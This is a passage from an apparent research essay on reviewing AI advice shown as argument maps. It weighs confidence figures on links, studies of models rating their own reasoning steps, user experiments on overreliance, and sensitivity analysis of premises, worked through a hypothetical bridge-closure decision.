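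Of the 102 participants who gave a usable reply, 75 would have preferred a direct recommendation to being questioned, and 22 preferred the questions. Some complained of too much information, and others said the questions made them doubt themselves. Participants also didn't become significantly better at judging later houses on their own.

The fall in overreliance was significant only among people who knew more about the housing market, people with a degree and people who were very familiar with AI. Tian and colleagues compared many subgroups, so some of these results may be due to chance. They are mildly encouraging for an official who knows a lot about bridges, and less so for a councillor who doesn't.

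*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a classroom experiment. Students investigated climate change with an AI designed to ask questions instead of answering them. Their decision-making improved more than that of students who did the same investigation without AI, and the researchers flagged none of the 90 as over-reliant. But an AI that mostly asks questions gives students few answers to over-rely on, whereas the official has a finished recommendation in front of her.

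For the bridge, the questions could start from the official's own ratings or from a short map she has drawn. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a language-model system that does something similar for essays. It identifies the claims and evidence in a person's text, checks whether each piece of evidence logically supports its claim, and generates questions about the links that fail.

Tian and colleagues could calculate which questions to ask because they had records of 2,930 house sales. No city has thousands of comparable bridge closures with known right answers, so a language model would have to choose its questions using general knowledge. Tian and colleagues warn that critiques written this way can sound plausible without matching the evidence in the field. Suppose the official rated A3 at 0.2 because the contractor has a free crew this autumn. Asking whether that crew has the steel it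 needs could change her mind for a good reason. A question about whether contractors are generally reliable would take about as long to answer, and might only make her less confident.

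## Can a confidence figure on each link guide reviewers to the errors?

An official may have time to question only one or two parts of an argument map. A confidence figure on each link is meant to show her where to start. This helps only if wrong links get lower figures than sound ones and she checks the links with the lowest figures. One experiment put such figures on an argument map. The rest of the evidence comes from maths solutions, computer code and answers to factual questions.

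### What does the figure measure?

A confidence figure on a link can mean at least three things, and what a reviewer should check depends on which is meant. Suppose the AI prints 0.6 on the link between line A and the conclusion that the city should close the bridge. The official might read it as the chance that the premises are true, and ring the contractor about A3, the premise that repairs can't finish in time. But it might be the chance that closure follows if all three premises are true. Then the contractor can't help, and she should ask an engineer whether lorries could cross one at a time. Or it might be the chance that everything in line A is right up to this point, in which case she can tell from a low figure that something is wrong but not where.

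The figures on the bridge map are all for premises, so they don't cover the inference. A map needs separate, labeled figures for premises and links, but even then a missing premise gets no figure.

An AI asked for two different confidence ratings may give nearly the same number for both. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models rate each step of a maths solution and also rate whether the solution was still on track. The on-track rating should never be higher than the lowest step rating so far, because a solution is on track only if every step is right. At the models' first mistakes, the two ratings differed by less than half a point on average. One model's on-track rating was about 9 points higher than its step ratings implied.

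### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that 80% of the links marked 0.8 are sound. They discriminate if wrong links tend to get lower figures than sound ones. Researchers usually score discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong link has a lower figure than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means every wrong link has a lower figure than every sound one, and random figures would score 0.5.

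An AI's confidence figures can be good on calibration and poor on discrimination, or the reverse. If nine links in ten are sound and the AI writes 0.9 on all of them, its figures are perfectly calibrated, but the wrong link looks the same as the rest. If it writes 0.99 on every sound link and 0.95 on every wrong one, it is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but an official who started with the lowest figures would find the errors straight away. She needs discrimination to choose which link to check, and calibration to decide whether 0.95 is good enough to act on.

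Improving a model's calibration can damage its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, measured the probability that nine openly available models gave to their final answers on multiple-choice questions, and found all nine overconfident. They then told the models to avoid phrases that tended to go with high confidence. For one version of Llama, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 24.5 points to 7.9, but its discrimination score fell from 0.69 to 0.53 and its share of right answers from 62% to 25%. A vendor could therefore advertise the smaller gap even though the model's confidence had become a worse guide to its errors.

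### Does an AI know which of its steps are wrong?

The four models in Theron's experiment were small, with 7 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They made 15,200 attempts at maths problems, and Theron kept the problems that each model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then found the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Theron checked 30 of these solutions by hand and picked the same step in 28.

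| Model | Faulty solutions | "On track" rating at the first wrong step | Average rating in error-free solutions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 |

The ratings for individual steps were just as high and no better at distinguishing correct steps from mistakes. A reviewer looking for a sudden drop in confidence would also have found few of the mistakes. The on-track rating fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's first mistakes and at fewer than 2% of the other models'.

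Larger models might do better, but the available results aren't encouraging. Phi-4 was the largest and most accurate of the four, yet its ratings were the least informative, though this rests on only 66 errors. Ozaki and colleagues also found overconfidence in six models built for extended reasoning. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a study of four open models, found that wrong programs often come with about as much confidence as right ones.

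*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single steps with three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The models' own probabilities that a step was true had discrimination scores between 0.40 and 0.53.

None of these experiments tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, which may rate their own steps more accurately. Theron's models also had to rate each step while they were still solving the problem, and a model that rereads a finished map might detect more errors. A city can test a model by planting errors in practice maps and comparing the confidence figures on the wrong links with those on the sound ones.

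### Estimating confidence from outside

Software can test how stable an AI's reasoning is instead of asking the AI how sure it is. Liu and colleagues had a model solve each problem 20 times and looked for steps that recurred across the correct solutions. Steps that fit this common pattern score higher than steps that depart from it. The better of their two methods represents each solution as a graph and learns which parts the correct solutions share. Its discrimination scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 across three models and three sets of problems, well above those of the models' own ratings.

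Its scores were still poorly calibrated, with average gaps of 18 to 41 points between confidence and accuracy. An official could use them to rank links but shouldn't read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the link is correct.

The method is also trained on problems with known answers, which a city doesn't have for bridge closures. Liu and colleagues tried substituting the model's most common answer for the known one. On questions that required combining several facts, discrimination barely changed for two models (0.81 to 0.78 for one, 0.66 both times for the other) but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for the third, whose most common answers were much less reliable. Twenty solutions can also share a mistake. If the survey crew misread the cracks, every draft based on their report will agree on A1.

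Another approach is to disturb the model slightly and see which steps change. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, added a tiny amount of noise to the numbers that represent words inside a model, then measured how much the probability of each word in its answer changed. In one puzzle about footballers swapping positions, the model wrote that a player was now "left" midfielder when the correct answer was "right". The word "left" was unusually sensitive to the noise.

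A simpler method, which flags any word the model was unlikely to write, can flag words that aren't errors. When the same model began a sentence with "At the end of the match", the word "At" had a probability of only 25%, because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. The noise hardly affected "At", so the new method did not flag it.

Wen and colleagues then flagged the most sensitive fifth of the steps in each faulty solution. The best version of their method flagged the first mistake in 50% to 59% of maths and logic solutions, compared with the 20% expected from flagging at random. With newer models on harder science questions, the figure was 43% to 50%. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so it can't run on a commercial AI that returns only text.

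Premises and links may need different methods. When Wen and colleagues looked for false claims in AI-written biographies, comparing repeated answers distinguished true claims from false ones well (0.78 to 0.89), but adding noise did not (0.58 to 0.68). Adding noise worked better for mistakes in maths and logic. By analogy, comparing repeated answers might help with a factual premise such as B1, that a bypass opens by spring, and adding noise might help with the inference from line A to closure. Neither team tested maps or policy advice.

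### Ten links, one of them wrong

Even a fairly good marker produces more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose a map has ten links, one of them wrong, and a marker flags 80% of wrong links and 20% of sound ones. The marker's discrimination score would be 0.8, about equal to the best result from Liu and colleagues. On average, it would flag 0.8 wrong links and 1.8 sound ones (9 × 0.2), so about 31% of its flags would be correct (0.8 / 2.6).

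The table compares this marker with the results from Wen and colleagues, as if their solutions also had ten steps and one mistake.

| Marker | Links flagged | Chance of flagging the wrong link | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined marker | 2.6 | 80% | 31% |
| Added noise, maths and logic | 2 | 50–59% | 25–30% |
| Added noise, harder science questions | 2 | 43–50% | 22–25% |
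| Two links chosen at random | 2 | 20% | 10% |

Whether the imagined marker helps depends on how many links the official would have checked without it. If she has time for only two or three, checking the flagged ones will include the wrong link 80% of the time, compared with 26% if she picks the same number at random. If she would otherwise have read all ten, the flags can do harm, because the wrong link is unflagged one time in five. If she skips the unflagged links, she will then miss an error she might have caught.

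She also can't treat a flag as a reason to reject the advice, because the same marker would put at least one flag on 89% of maps whose ten links were all sound.

Theron's experiment included a test of what false flags do to an AI that is solving a problem. After some steps, Theron replaced the model's own confidence rating with 10%. On wrong steps, this made the models more likely to recover and reach the right answer. On sound steps, it made them abandon good reasoning. Flags therefore do more good than harm only if a large enough share of them are right:

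share needed = harm on sound steps / (harm on sound steps + gain on wrong steps)

Llama was told to recheck its work whenever the on-track rating was below 50%. Under that instruction, a rating of 10% instead of 95% raised its success rate by 15.9 points when the step was wrong and cut it by 22.8 points when the step was sound. At least 59% of low ratings would therefore have to flag steps that really were wrong for the flags to help overall. Across the four models, with and without the instruction, this minimum ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. Flags that are right 31% of the time would help in only two of these eight cases.

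People may react less strongly than these models did, but the formula still applies to an official. The harm is small if she only rereads a flagged link and much larger if she rejects good advice because of the flag.

### What do people do with the figures?

The closest test of per-link confidence used real argument maps. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them a language model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a map with the answer in the middle, points for and against it around it, and the AI's own uncertainty figure on each point. A second group saw one figure for the whole answer, a third saw each word shaded by how unlikely the model had been to write it, and a fourth saw neither figures nor shading. People could search the web or open links to check the answer.

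People who saw the map with figures did less outside checking and were less confident in their own answers, but they agreed with the AI no more often. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often, which is no advantage when half its answers are wrong. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

This result counts against per-link figures, because people seem to have relied on them when the figures should have prompted them to check. But no group saw a map without figures, so the diagram may have made people feel they had checked enough. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose to show typical figures, which often stay high when the answer is wrong. If the figures barely differed between good and bad points, nobody could have used them to find errors.

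Better markers help somewhat. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers faulty code written by an AI. Some of the code had highlights on the words the AI had been least likely to write, and some had highlights on the words that most programmers in an earlier group had changed when fixing the same code. The second kind of highlight was close to the best possible, because it drew on other people's corrections of the same mistakes.

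| | No highlights | AI's own probabilities | Earlier programmers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed by the final code | 38% | 30% | 50% |

The programmers worked significantly faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with highlights based on the AI's probabilities. With only 30 people, the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlights based on the AI's probabilities hardly changed which words people edited, and one programmer called them noise and ignored them.

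This experiment shows no real sign that people neglect whatever has no flag. Programmers with the better highlights left 87% of the unhighlighted words alone, while those with no highlights left 79% of all words alone. But the 79% includes the faulty words that the highlights would have marked. Without those words, the paper's other figures imply that programmers with no highlights also left about 87% alone. This result may not carry over to officials, who can't test a bridge closure the way these programmers could test their code.

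Two larger experiments on highlighting in text had conflicting results. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues with law-school questions and jars of beans, highlighting uncertain words changed people's reliance less than either the reminder to verify or the advice with its answer left out, and it gave people a worse opinion of the AI. All three interventions tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found that people relied too much on an AI search tool when it was wrong, but that colour-coded highlighting helped them detect its errors and make more accurate decisions. The quality of the highlights may explain the difference, but the tasks were also very different.

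A low confidence figure may matter less to a reviewer who already agrees with the conclusion. In Park and colleagues' study of moral judgments, agreement with the AI's verdict affected people's trust more than any other factor, even when the reasoning was flawed.

### Numbers, words or colours?

None of these studies compared all three on the same advice, so a designer has only hints. The programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) found that people preferred answers in which colours showed how factual each phrase was likely to be over plain text, trusted them more, and felt they were easier to check. These are opinions, and more trust is a benefit only if the answer is reliable.

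The wording used to express uncertainty can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A map would have to fit such a phrase onto a short link.

Extra marks also add clutter. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that draws an AI's reasoning steps to help people find the faulty ones. Users rated it highly for locating errors, but when one step affected many later ones, the lines piled up and hid the structure. A bridge map with a number on every premise and link could have the same problem, so it may be better to mark only the two or three most doubtful.

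### Giving the reviewer something to check

Several programmers complained that a highlight showed where to look but not what was wrong. A confidence figure of 0.6 on A3 has the same problem. The official can see that the AI's claim about the repairs is somewhat uncertain, but she has nothing to check the claim against.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested more informative cues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Everyone saw an AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

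| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10, so people got better at telling the two apart. These sources were real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages would probably not help, and might make a wrong answer look better supported.

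Contradictions also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. In one explanation, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Only three explanations had contradictions, all of them for wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction in an otherwise sound explanation would make people reject it.

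Both cues could go on a map. The AI could put links to the repair schedule and the contractor's latest report beside A3. Software could also mark two boxes that contradict each other, as Kim and colleagues suggest doing for text. If repairs run past two years in A3 but the contractor finishes next summer in another box, the official knows to ask how long the repairs will take.

But people have to open the sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them, although the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. In the medical experiment, people who saw a map with figures did less outside checking, so a figure printed next to a source might make the official less likely to open it. A designer could hide the figure until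 she has read the source.

Even a reliable figure wouldn't show how much a doubtful step matters. The lowest figure on the bridge map is on B2, the step about the cost of diverting lorries, but line A doesn't depend on that step.

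## How can a map show which premise the conclusion depends on most?

To see how much a premise matters, an official can suppose it is false and check what happens to the conclusion. If B2 is false and diverting lorries costs more than weekly inspections, line A still gives the city a reason to close the bridge. If A3 is false and repairs can finish in time, only the weaker line B is left. The advice therefore depends more on A3, even though B2 has the lowest figure on the map. A sensitivity display runs this test on every premise and shows the results. The methods behind it come from military planning, philosophy and safety engineering. Some of them use diagrams much like argument maps, but with arguments written by people rather than an AI.

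### Load-bearing assumptions

Planners have long done this test without numbers. RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) tells planners to list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out the important ones, which are those that would require significant changes to the plan if they were false.

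An assumption can be important in the everyday sense and still fail this test. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on one occasion, so the assumption that it would fight with allies failed. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective passed, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they weren't.

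Planners then ask whether anything could plausibly make the assumption false within the period the plan covers. If so, the assumption is vulnerable. They look for warning signs that it is failing, ways to influence whether it fails, and ways to prepare in case it does. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar describes the target as "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions". On the bridge map, A3 is both, because Line A needs it and the contractor could make it false by hiring a second crew.

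When Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a plan for future Army operations, they found 23 assumptions, 15 that the planners had written down and 8 that they had left unstated. Of the examples in the report, only the unstated ones arguably passed the test of importance. This is one case, and the researchers chose the examples, but it suggests that a map may leave out the premise that matters most. They also accept that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, and recommend repeating the exercise in each planning cycle.

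Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called a key assumptions check. They write down their current judgment and list the premises it needs, including unstated ones. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and under what conditions it might not be. They then keep only the premises that must be true for the judgment to hold.

Neither method needs numbers, which helps when nobody has good ones. But neither comes with much evidence that it improves decisions. Dewar and colleagues say the general test of a planning method is whether planners find it useful. The what-if questions in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues required much the same kind of thinking and didn't help people find errors in an AI's plans.

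### Rules for combining the figures

A computer can do the test for every premise at once, but it needs a rule for calculating the conclusion's figure from the premises' figures. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends the simplest rule, the weakest link principle, under which an argument is as strong as its least justified premise or its weakest inference, whichever is lower. If we ignore the inferences, line A has a strength of 0.6, from A3, and line B has 0.5, from B2. When separate lines support the same conclusion, Pollock takes the stronger one, so the conclusion gets 0.6.

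The main alternative is to treat the figures as probabilities and multiply them. Pollock objects that this would make it impossible to rely on many premises at once. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only 0.37. Yet an engineer will use 100 measurements to calculate the size of a bridge girder.

The chance that all 100 measurements are correct really is 0.37, but the engineer doesn't need them all to be correct, because the girder is thick enough to allow for a few small errors. Line A has no such margin, because it fails if any one of its three premises is false. The chance that it holds should therefore drop with each uncertain premise.

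The minimum rule would also make a poor sensitivity display, because it would show the official only that A3 matters. She could cut A1 from 0.95 to 0.65 without changing the result, since A3 would still be lower.

Pollock's reason for not adding up separate lines is more persuasive. A second witness's report usually makes an event more credible, but it makes the event less credible in a community where people back each other up only when they are lying. The combined strength depends on how the witnesses are connected, so no fixed formula can calculate it. But Pollock also says that two independent reasons for an action normally justify it better than one. Closing a bridge is an action, so even on Pollock's view, counting only the stronger line may be wrong for this map.

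The probability rule has two steps if the premises are independent. Joint premises must all be true, so their probabilities are multiplied together. Separate lines only have to avoid failing together, so it is their chances of failure that get multiplied:

line A = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513

line B = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

support for closure = 1 − (1 − 0.513) × (1 − 0.35) = 1 − 0.487 × 0.65 = 0.683

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the last step the "product of doubts" and apply it to safety evidence. If testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90% confident, multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives a combined doubt of 0.5%.

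The 0.683 is the chance that at least one line has only true premises. It isn't the chance that the city should close the bridge, because the calculation assumes that both links hold. If there were only a 0.6 chance that closure follows from line A, perhaps because lorries could cross one at a time, line A would fall to 0.308 and support to 0.550.

This calculation has no place for objections. Gradual semantics, a family of rules from computer science, was designed for them. Each rule takes a graph of arguments and objections and gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1. In a weighted graph, each argument also starts with a weight of its own, which might reflect trust in its source. One well-known rule, the weighted h-categorizer, is:

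strength = own weight / (1 + total strength of the objections)

Suppose A1 has a weight of 0.95 and faces one objection of strength 0.5, that a second survey found half as many cracks. A1's strength falls to 0.95 / 1.5, or 0.63. If someone then raises an objection of strength 1 to the second survey, for instance that its crew never looked under the deck, the strength of the first objection falls to 0.25 and A1's strength rises to 0.76.

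Pollock would subtract the objection instead, which leaves A1 at 0.45. The choice of rule therefore affects which premise looks weakest. With the second survey on the map, A3 still has the lowest figure in line A under the h-categorizer, but A1 has the lowest under Pollock's rule. These strengths aren't probabilities either, so an official can't check them against how often such premises turn out to be true.

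### Three weakest links on one map

Even with a single rule, the "weakest link" can mean several things. The table uses the probability rule. The plausible ranges, which are invented like the rest of the example, show how far each figure might move once someone looked into it.

| Premise | Figure | Change in support per unit | Loss if false | Plausible range | Swing across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
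| A1: survey accurate | 0.95 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.50–0.99 | 0.172 |
| A2: cracks reach limit | 0.90 | 0.371 | 0.333 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.037 |
| A3: repairs too late | 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.056 |
| B1: bypass opens | 0.70 | 0.244 | 0.170 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.049 |
| B2: diversion cheaper | 0.50 | 0.341 | 0.170 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.068 |

**B2 has the lowest figure, so it is the premise the AI is least sure about.** That figure does not reflect the other premises or line A.

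**A3 has the steepest effect.** A small correction to its figure would change the result more than the same correction to any other. For a premise in line A, the effect is the product of the other two premises' figures and the chance that line B fails. For A3 that is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.556, so raising A3 by 0.1 would raise support by about 0.056. Within a line, the premise with the lowest figure always has the steepest effect. The two measures give different results here only because B2 belongs to the weaker line.

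**A1 has the widest swing.** A premise's swing shows how far checking it could move the conclusion. The AI gives A1 a high figure, but suppose nobody knows how careful the survey crew was. Moving A1 from the bottom of its range to the top changes support by 0.172, compared with 0.056 for A3. Calling the crew could lower support from its present 0.683 by as much as 0.158, while more research on A3 could move it by at most 0.028 either way.

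Every premise in a line has the same loss if it is false, because the whole line then fails. The premises can be ranked by multiplying the chance that each is false by this loss, much as Dewar and colleagues look at both importance and vulnerability. That gives 0.4 × 0.333, or 0.133, for A3 and 0.5 × 0.170, or 0.085, for B2. A1 scores only 0.017, because the calculation assumes the AI's 0.95 is correct.

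The swing is the most useful measure for an official with time to check one premise, because it is the only one that depends on what checking could reveal. It is also the hardest to calculate, because someone has to supply the ranges. If an overconfident AI supplies them, they will be too narrow, and A1 may look safe when it isn't.

Whether a premise is load-bearing also depends on how much support the city requires before it closes the bridge. If it requires at least 0.5, only the premises in line A are load-bearing, because losing one of them leaves support at 0.35, while losing one in line B leaves it at 0.513. If the city required 0.6, all five premises would be load-bearing.

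A display could convert this into a tipping point for each premise, which is easier to use than a rate such as A3's 0.556 per unit. With a threshold of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the case for closure fails if A3 drops below 0.27, A2 below 0.40 or A1 below 0.43. No change to B1 or B2 alone would make it fail. An official who had put A3 at 0.2 before seeing the map would see that this disagreement alone is enough to make the case fail, because it lowers support to 0.461.

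Testing one premise at a time can still make a conclusion look safer than it is. Lowering A1 to 0.6 leaves support at 0.561, and lowering A3 to 0.4 leaves it at 0.572. Both results are above the threshold, but if both lower values are correct, support drops to 0.490, which is below it.

### When two premises share a source

All these figures assume the premises are independent. Suppose instead that A1 and B1 both rest on one report from the city's roads department, which covers the crack survey and the bypass's progress. Say the report has a 0.95 chance of being sound, and that A1 and B1 are both false if it isn't. The figures on the map can stay at 0.95 and 0.7, and support for closure falls only slightly, from 0.683 to 0.674.

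The official's priorities for checking change much more. If the report is unsound, both lines fail and support falls to zero, whereas losing A1 alone would have lowered it by 0.333. The report now has the largest effect per unit on the map, at 0.709 compared with 0.540 for A3. If its reliability could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99, the swing is 0.348, twice the swing for A1 when the premises were independent. A display that tests one box at a time would miss this because the report has no box, so the software has to test sources as well as premises.

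Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating limits on the support when nobody knows how the lines are related. Support is lowest, at 0.513, if line B holds only when line A does, because line B then adds nothing. It is highest, at 0.513 + 0.35 = 0.863, if the two lines never hold together. Dropping the assumption that the premises within each line are independent widens the limits to 0.45 and 1, which reflects the uncertainty but hardly helps an official decide.

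Premises in the same line often depend on each other by design. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety argument by Barrett and colleagues that a company would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of attack, revise its safety case and then take the system offline. Barrett and colleagues put the chances of these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22%. The steps don't need to be independent for this to be valid, because each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. A3, the premise that repairs can't finish "before then", also depends on earlier premises. Its 0.6 should therefore mean the chance that A3 is true if A1 and A2 are, and the map should label it that way.

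For more complicated cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which probabilities depend on which others. They built one for a program that had passed its tests, using figures they describe as "plucked from the air". It showed that a faulty program would still pass 33% of the time, partly because the standard for judging the test results was unreliable. The argument had assumed that this standard was correct. Requiring a specification that engineers could test properly cut the figure to 13%. Software can't produce such a network from an argument map alone, because the map doesn't contain the dependencies. Someone who understands the bridge would have to add them.

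### The case against calculating

Safety engineers have argued about calculations like these since the 1990s. To get approval for a railway system or an oil rig, a company may have to submit an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram of claims and evidence, much like an argument map. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in such arguments. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from nine of the techniques.

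In one example, the argument's conclusion was that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway cut the score for the evidence about one hazard from 0.8 to 0.05, to represent very bad evidence. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the technique, because the good evidence about other hazards hid the bad evidence about this one.

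They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped from 0.77 to 0.08. An engineer could therefore pass or fail the same system by choosing how finely to divide the list of hazards.

The bridge map has a version of this problem. If someone split B2 into a premise about the cost of diversions and a premise about the cost of inspections, each with a figure of about 0.71, line B would be as strong as before, but the lowest figure on the map would be on A3. Splitting A3 into two equal parts would cut the steepest effect from 0.556 to 0.430. Splitting a premise doesn't change the loss if it is false, which is a point in favour of that measure.

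A careless split also changes the total. If the AI divided A1 into two premises and gave each 0.95, support would fall from 0.683 to 0.667. Mistaking joint premises for separate lines causes a much larger error. If A1, A2 and A3 were each drawn as a separate line, support would rise to 0.999. An official should therefore check how the map groups its premises before she looks at any result calculated from it.

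Another of Graydon and Holloway's examples concerns missing premises. An argument that a system was safe relied on a list of hazards. When they cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who was almost certain that the list had gaps would still have calculated that the system was probably safe.

Missing premises are a bigger problem for a sensitivity display than for a simple total, because the display can rank only the premises on the map. Line B relies on an unstated premise that the bypass can bear the weight of lorries. If the official adds this premise and gives it 0.5, support falls to 0.598. Both lines also rely on an unstated premise that the city has the legal power to close the road. The conclusion depends on this premise most, since neither line justifies closure if it is false, but no display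 will flag it while it is missing from the map.

Graydon and Holloway's broadest objection is that nobody has trustworthy figures to put in. The papers they reviewed mostly relied on expert judgment, without good evidence that the experts' figures were accurate. People can then trust an exact-looking result more than a verbal judgment based on the same guesses. The tests of models' confidence in their own steps suggest that the figures on a map of AI advice have the same weakness.

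The ranking in a sensitivity display depends on the exact figures, even if the ranking matters more than the figures themselves, as defenders of these displays can argue. If B2 were 0.9 instead of 0.5, B1 would have the steepest effect, at 0.438, and A3's would fall to 0.316. Software could repeat the calculation with many slightly different figures and flag a premise only if it stays near the top of the ranking.

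Evidence on whether a formula can match human judgment is limited. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point. The formula's answers differed from the students' by about as much, between 0.7 and 1.1 points. But Cyra and Górski had used the same students' answers to set up the formula, and agreement between the formula and the students doesn't show that either was right.

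Bloomfield and Rushby reply to several of these objections. In their method, engineers calculate confidence only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and dealt with every serious objection, so an argument with very bad evidence about one hazard would never reach the calculation. They also multiply the result by confidence in the conditions that the argument relies on, such as the list of hazards being complete. In the hazard-list example, near-zero confidence that the list is complete would give near-zero confidence in safety.

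On dividing up hazards, they answer that real arguments have natural divisions, and that sensible people adjust their figures when the divisions change. For example, engineers who split one test campaign into ten should have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

These replies work better for safety engineering than for the bridge. An engineer can insist that every premise be established before any calculation, but a city often has to act on premises that nobody can establish. A map with A3 at 0.6 and B2 at 0.5 would fail the logical check. The reply about natural divisions also assumes that a careful person adjusts the figures, which a language model may not do.

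Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication can also produce odd results, such as lowering confidence when favourable evidence is added. In the example about unreachable code, testing alone gives 95% confidence, and adding the automatic analysis raises it to 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent enough, and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

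Their stronger point is that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. For the bridge, this suggests treating the calculation as a list of things to investigate, not as a reason to close the road.

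### Do people see the same weak point?

Reviewers may need a sensitivity display because the evidence suggests that they often disagree about which step matters most. In the study of six text formats by Lim and colleagues, people also picked the step that most directly led to the answer. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on which step introduced an important supporting fact or check ranged from 0.05 to 0.48.

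Breaking the reasoning into parts didn't increase agreement on the key step, which was 0.30 for plain step-by-step text, 0.19 for a series of smaller questions and 0.11 for a general template followed by its application. These differences are uncertain because only 50 people were spread over several problems, but none of the scores is high.

The low scores don't mean that most people were wrong. If an answer needs every step, as line A needs all three premises, there may be no single key step to agree on. The question was also about the step that leads most directly to the answer, which could be the last one, rather than the step that would do the most damage if it were false. If a city asked ten officials to name the weakest link without defining it, they would probably disagree in the same way, with some naming B2 and others A3 or A1.

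Graphs can bring people's judgments closer to formal rules. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) asked 98 master's students to rate, from 1 to 4, the strength of each argument in 16 short sets. Some students saw only text, and the others also saw a graph of which arguments attacked which. The researchers checked whether the ratings followed five principles that computer scientists proposed for gradual semantics.

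| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that nothing attacks is stronger than one under attack | 47% | 73% |
| An argument that nothing attacks gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |
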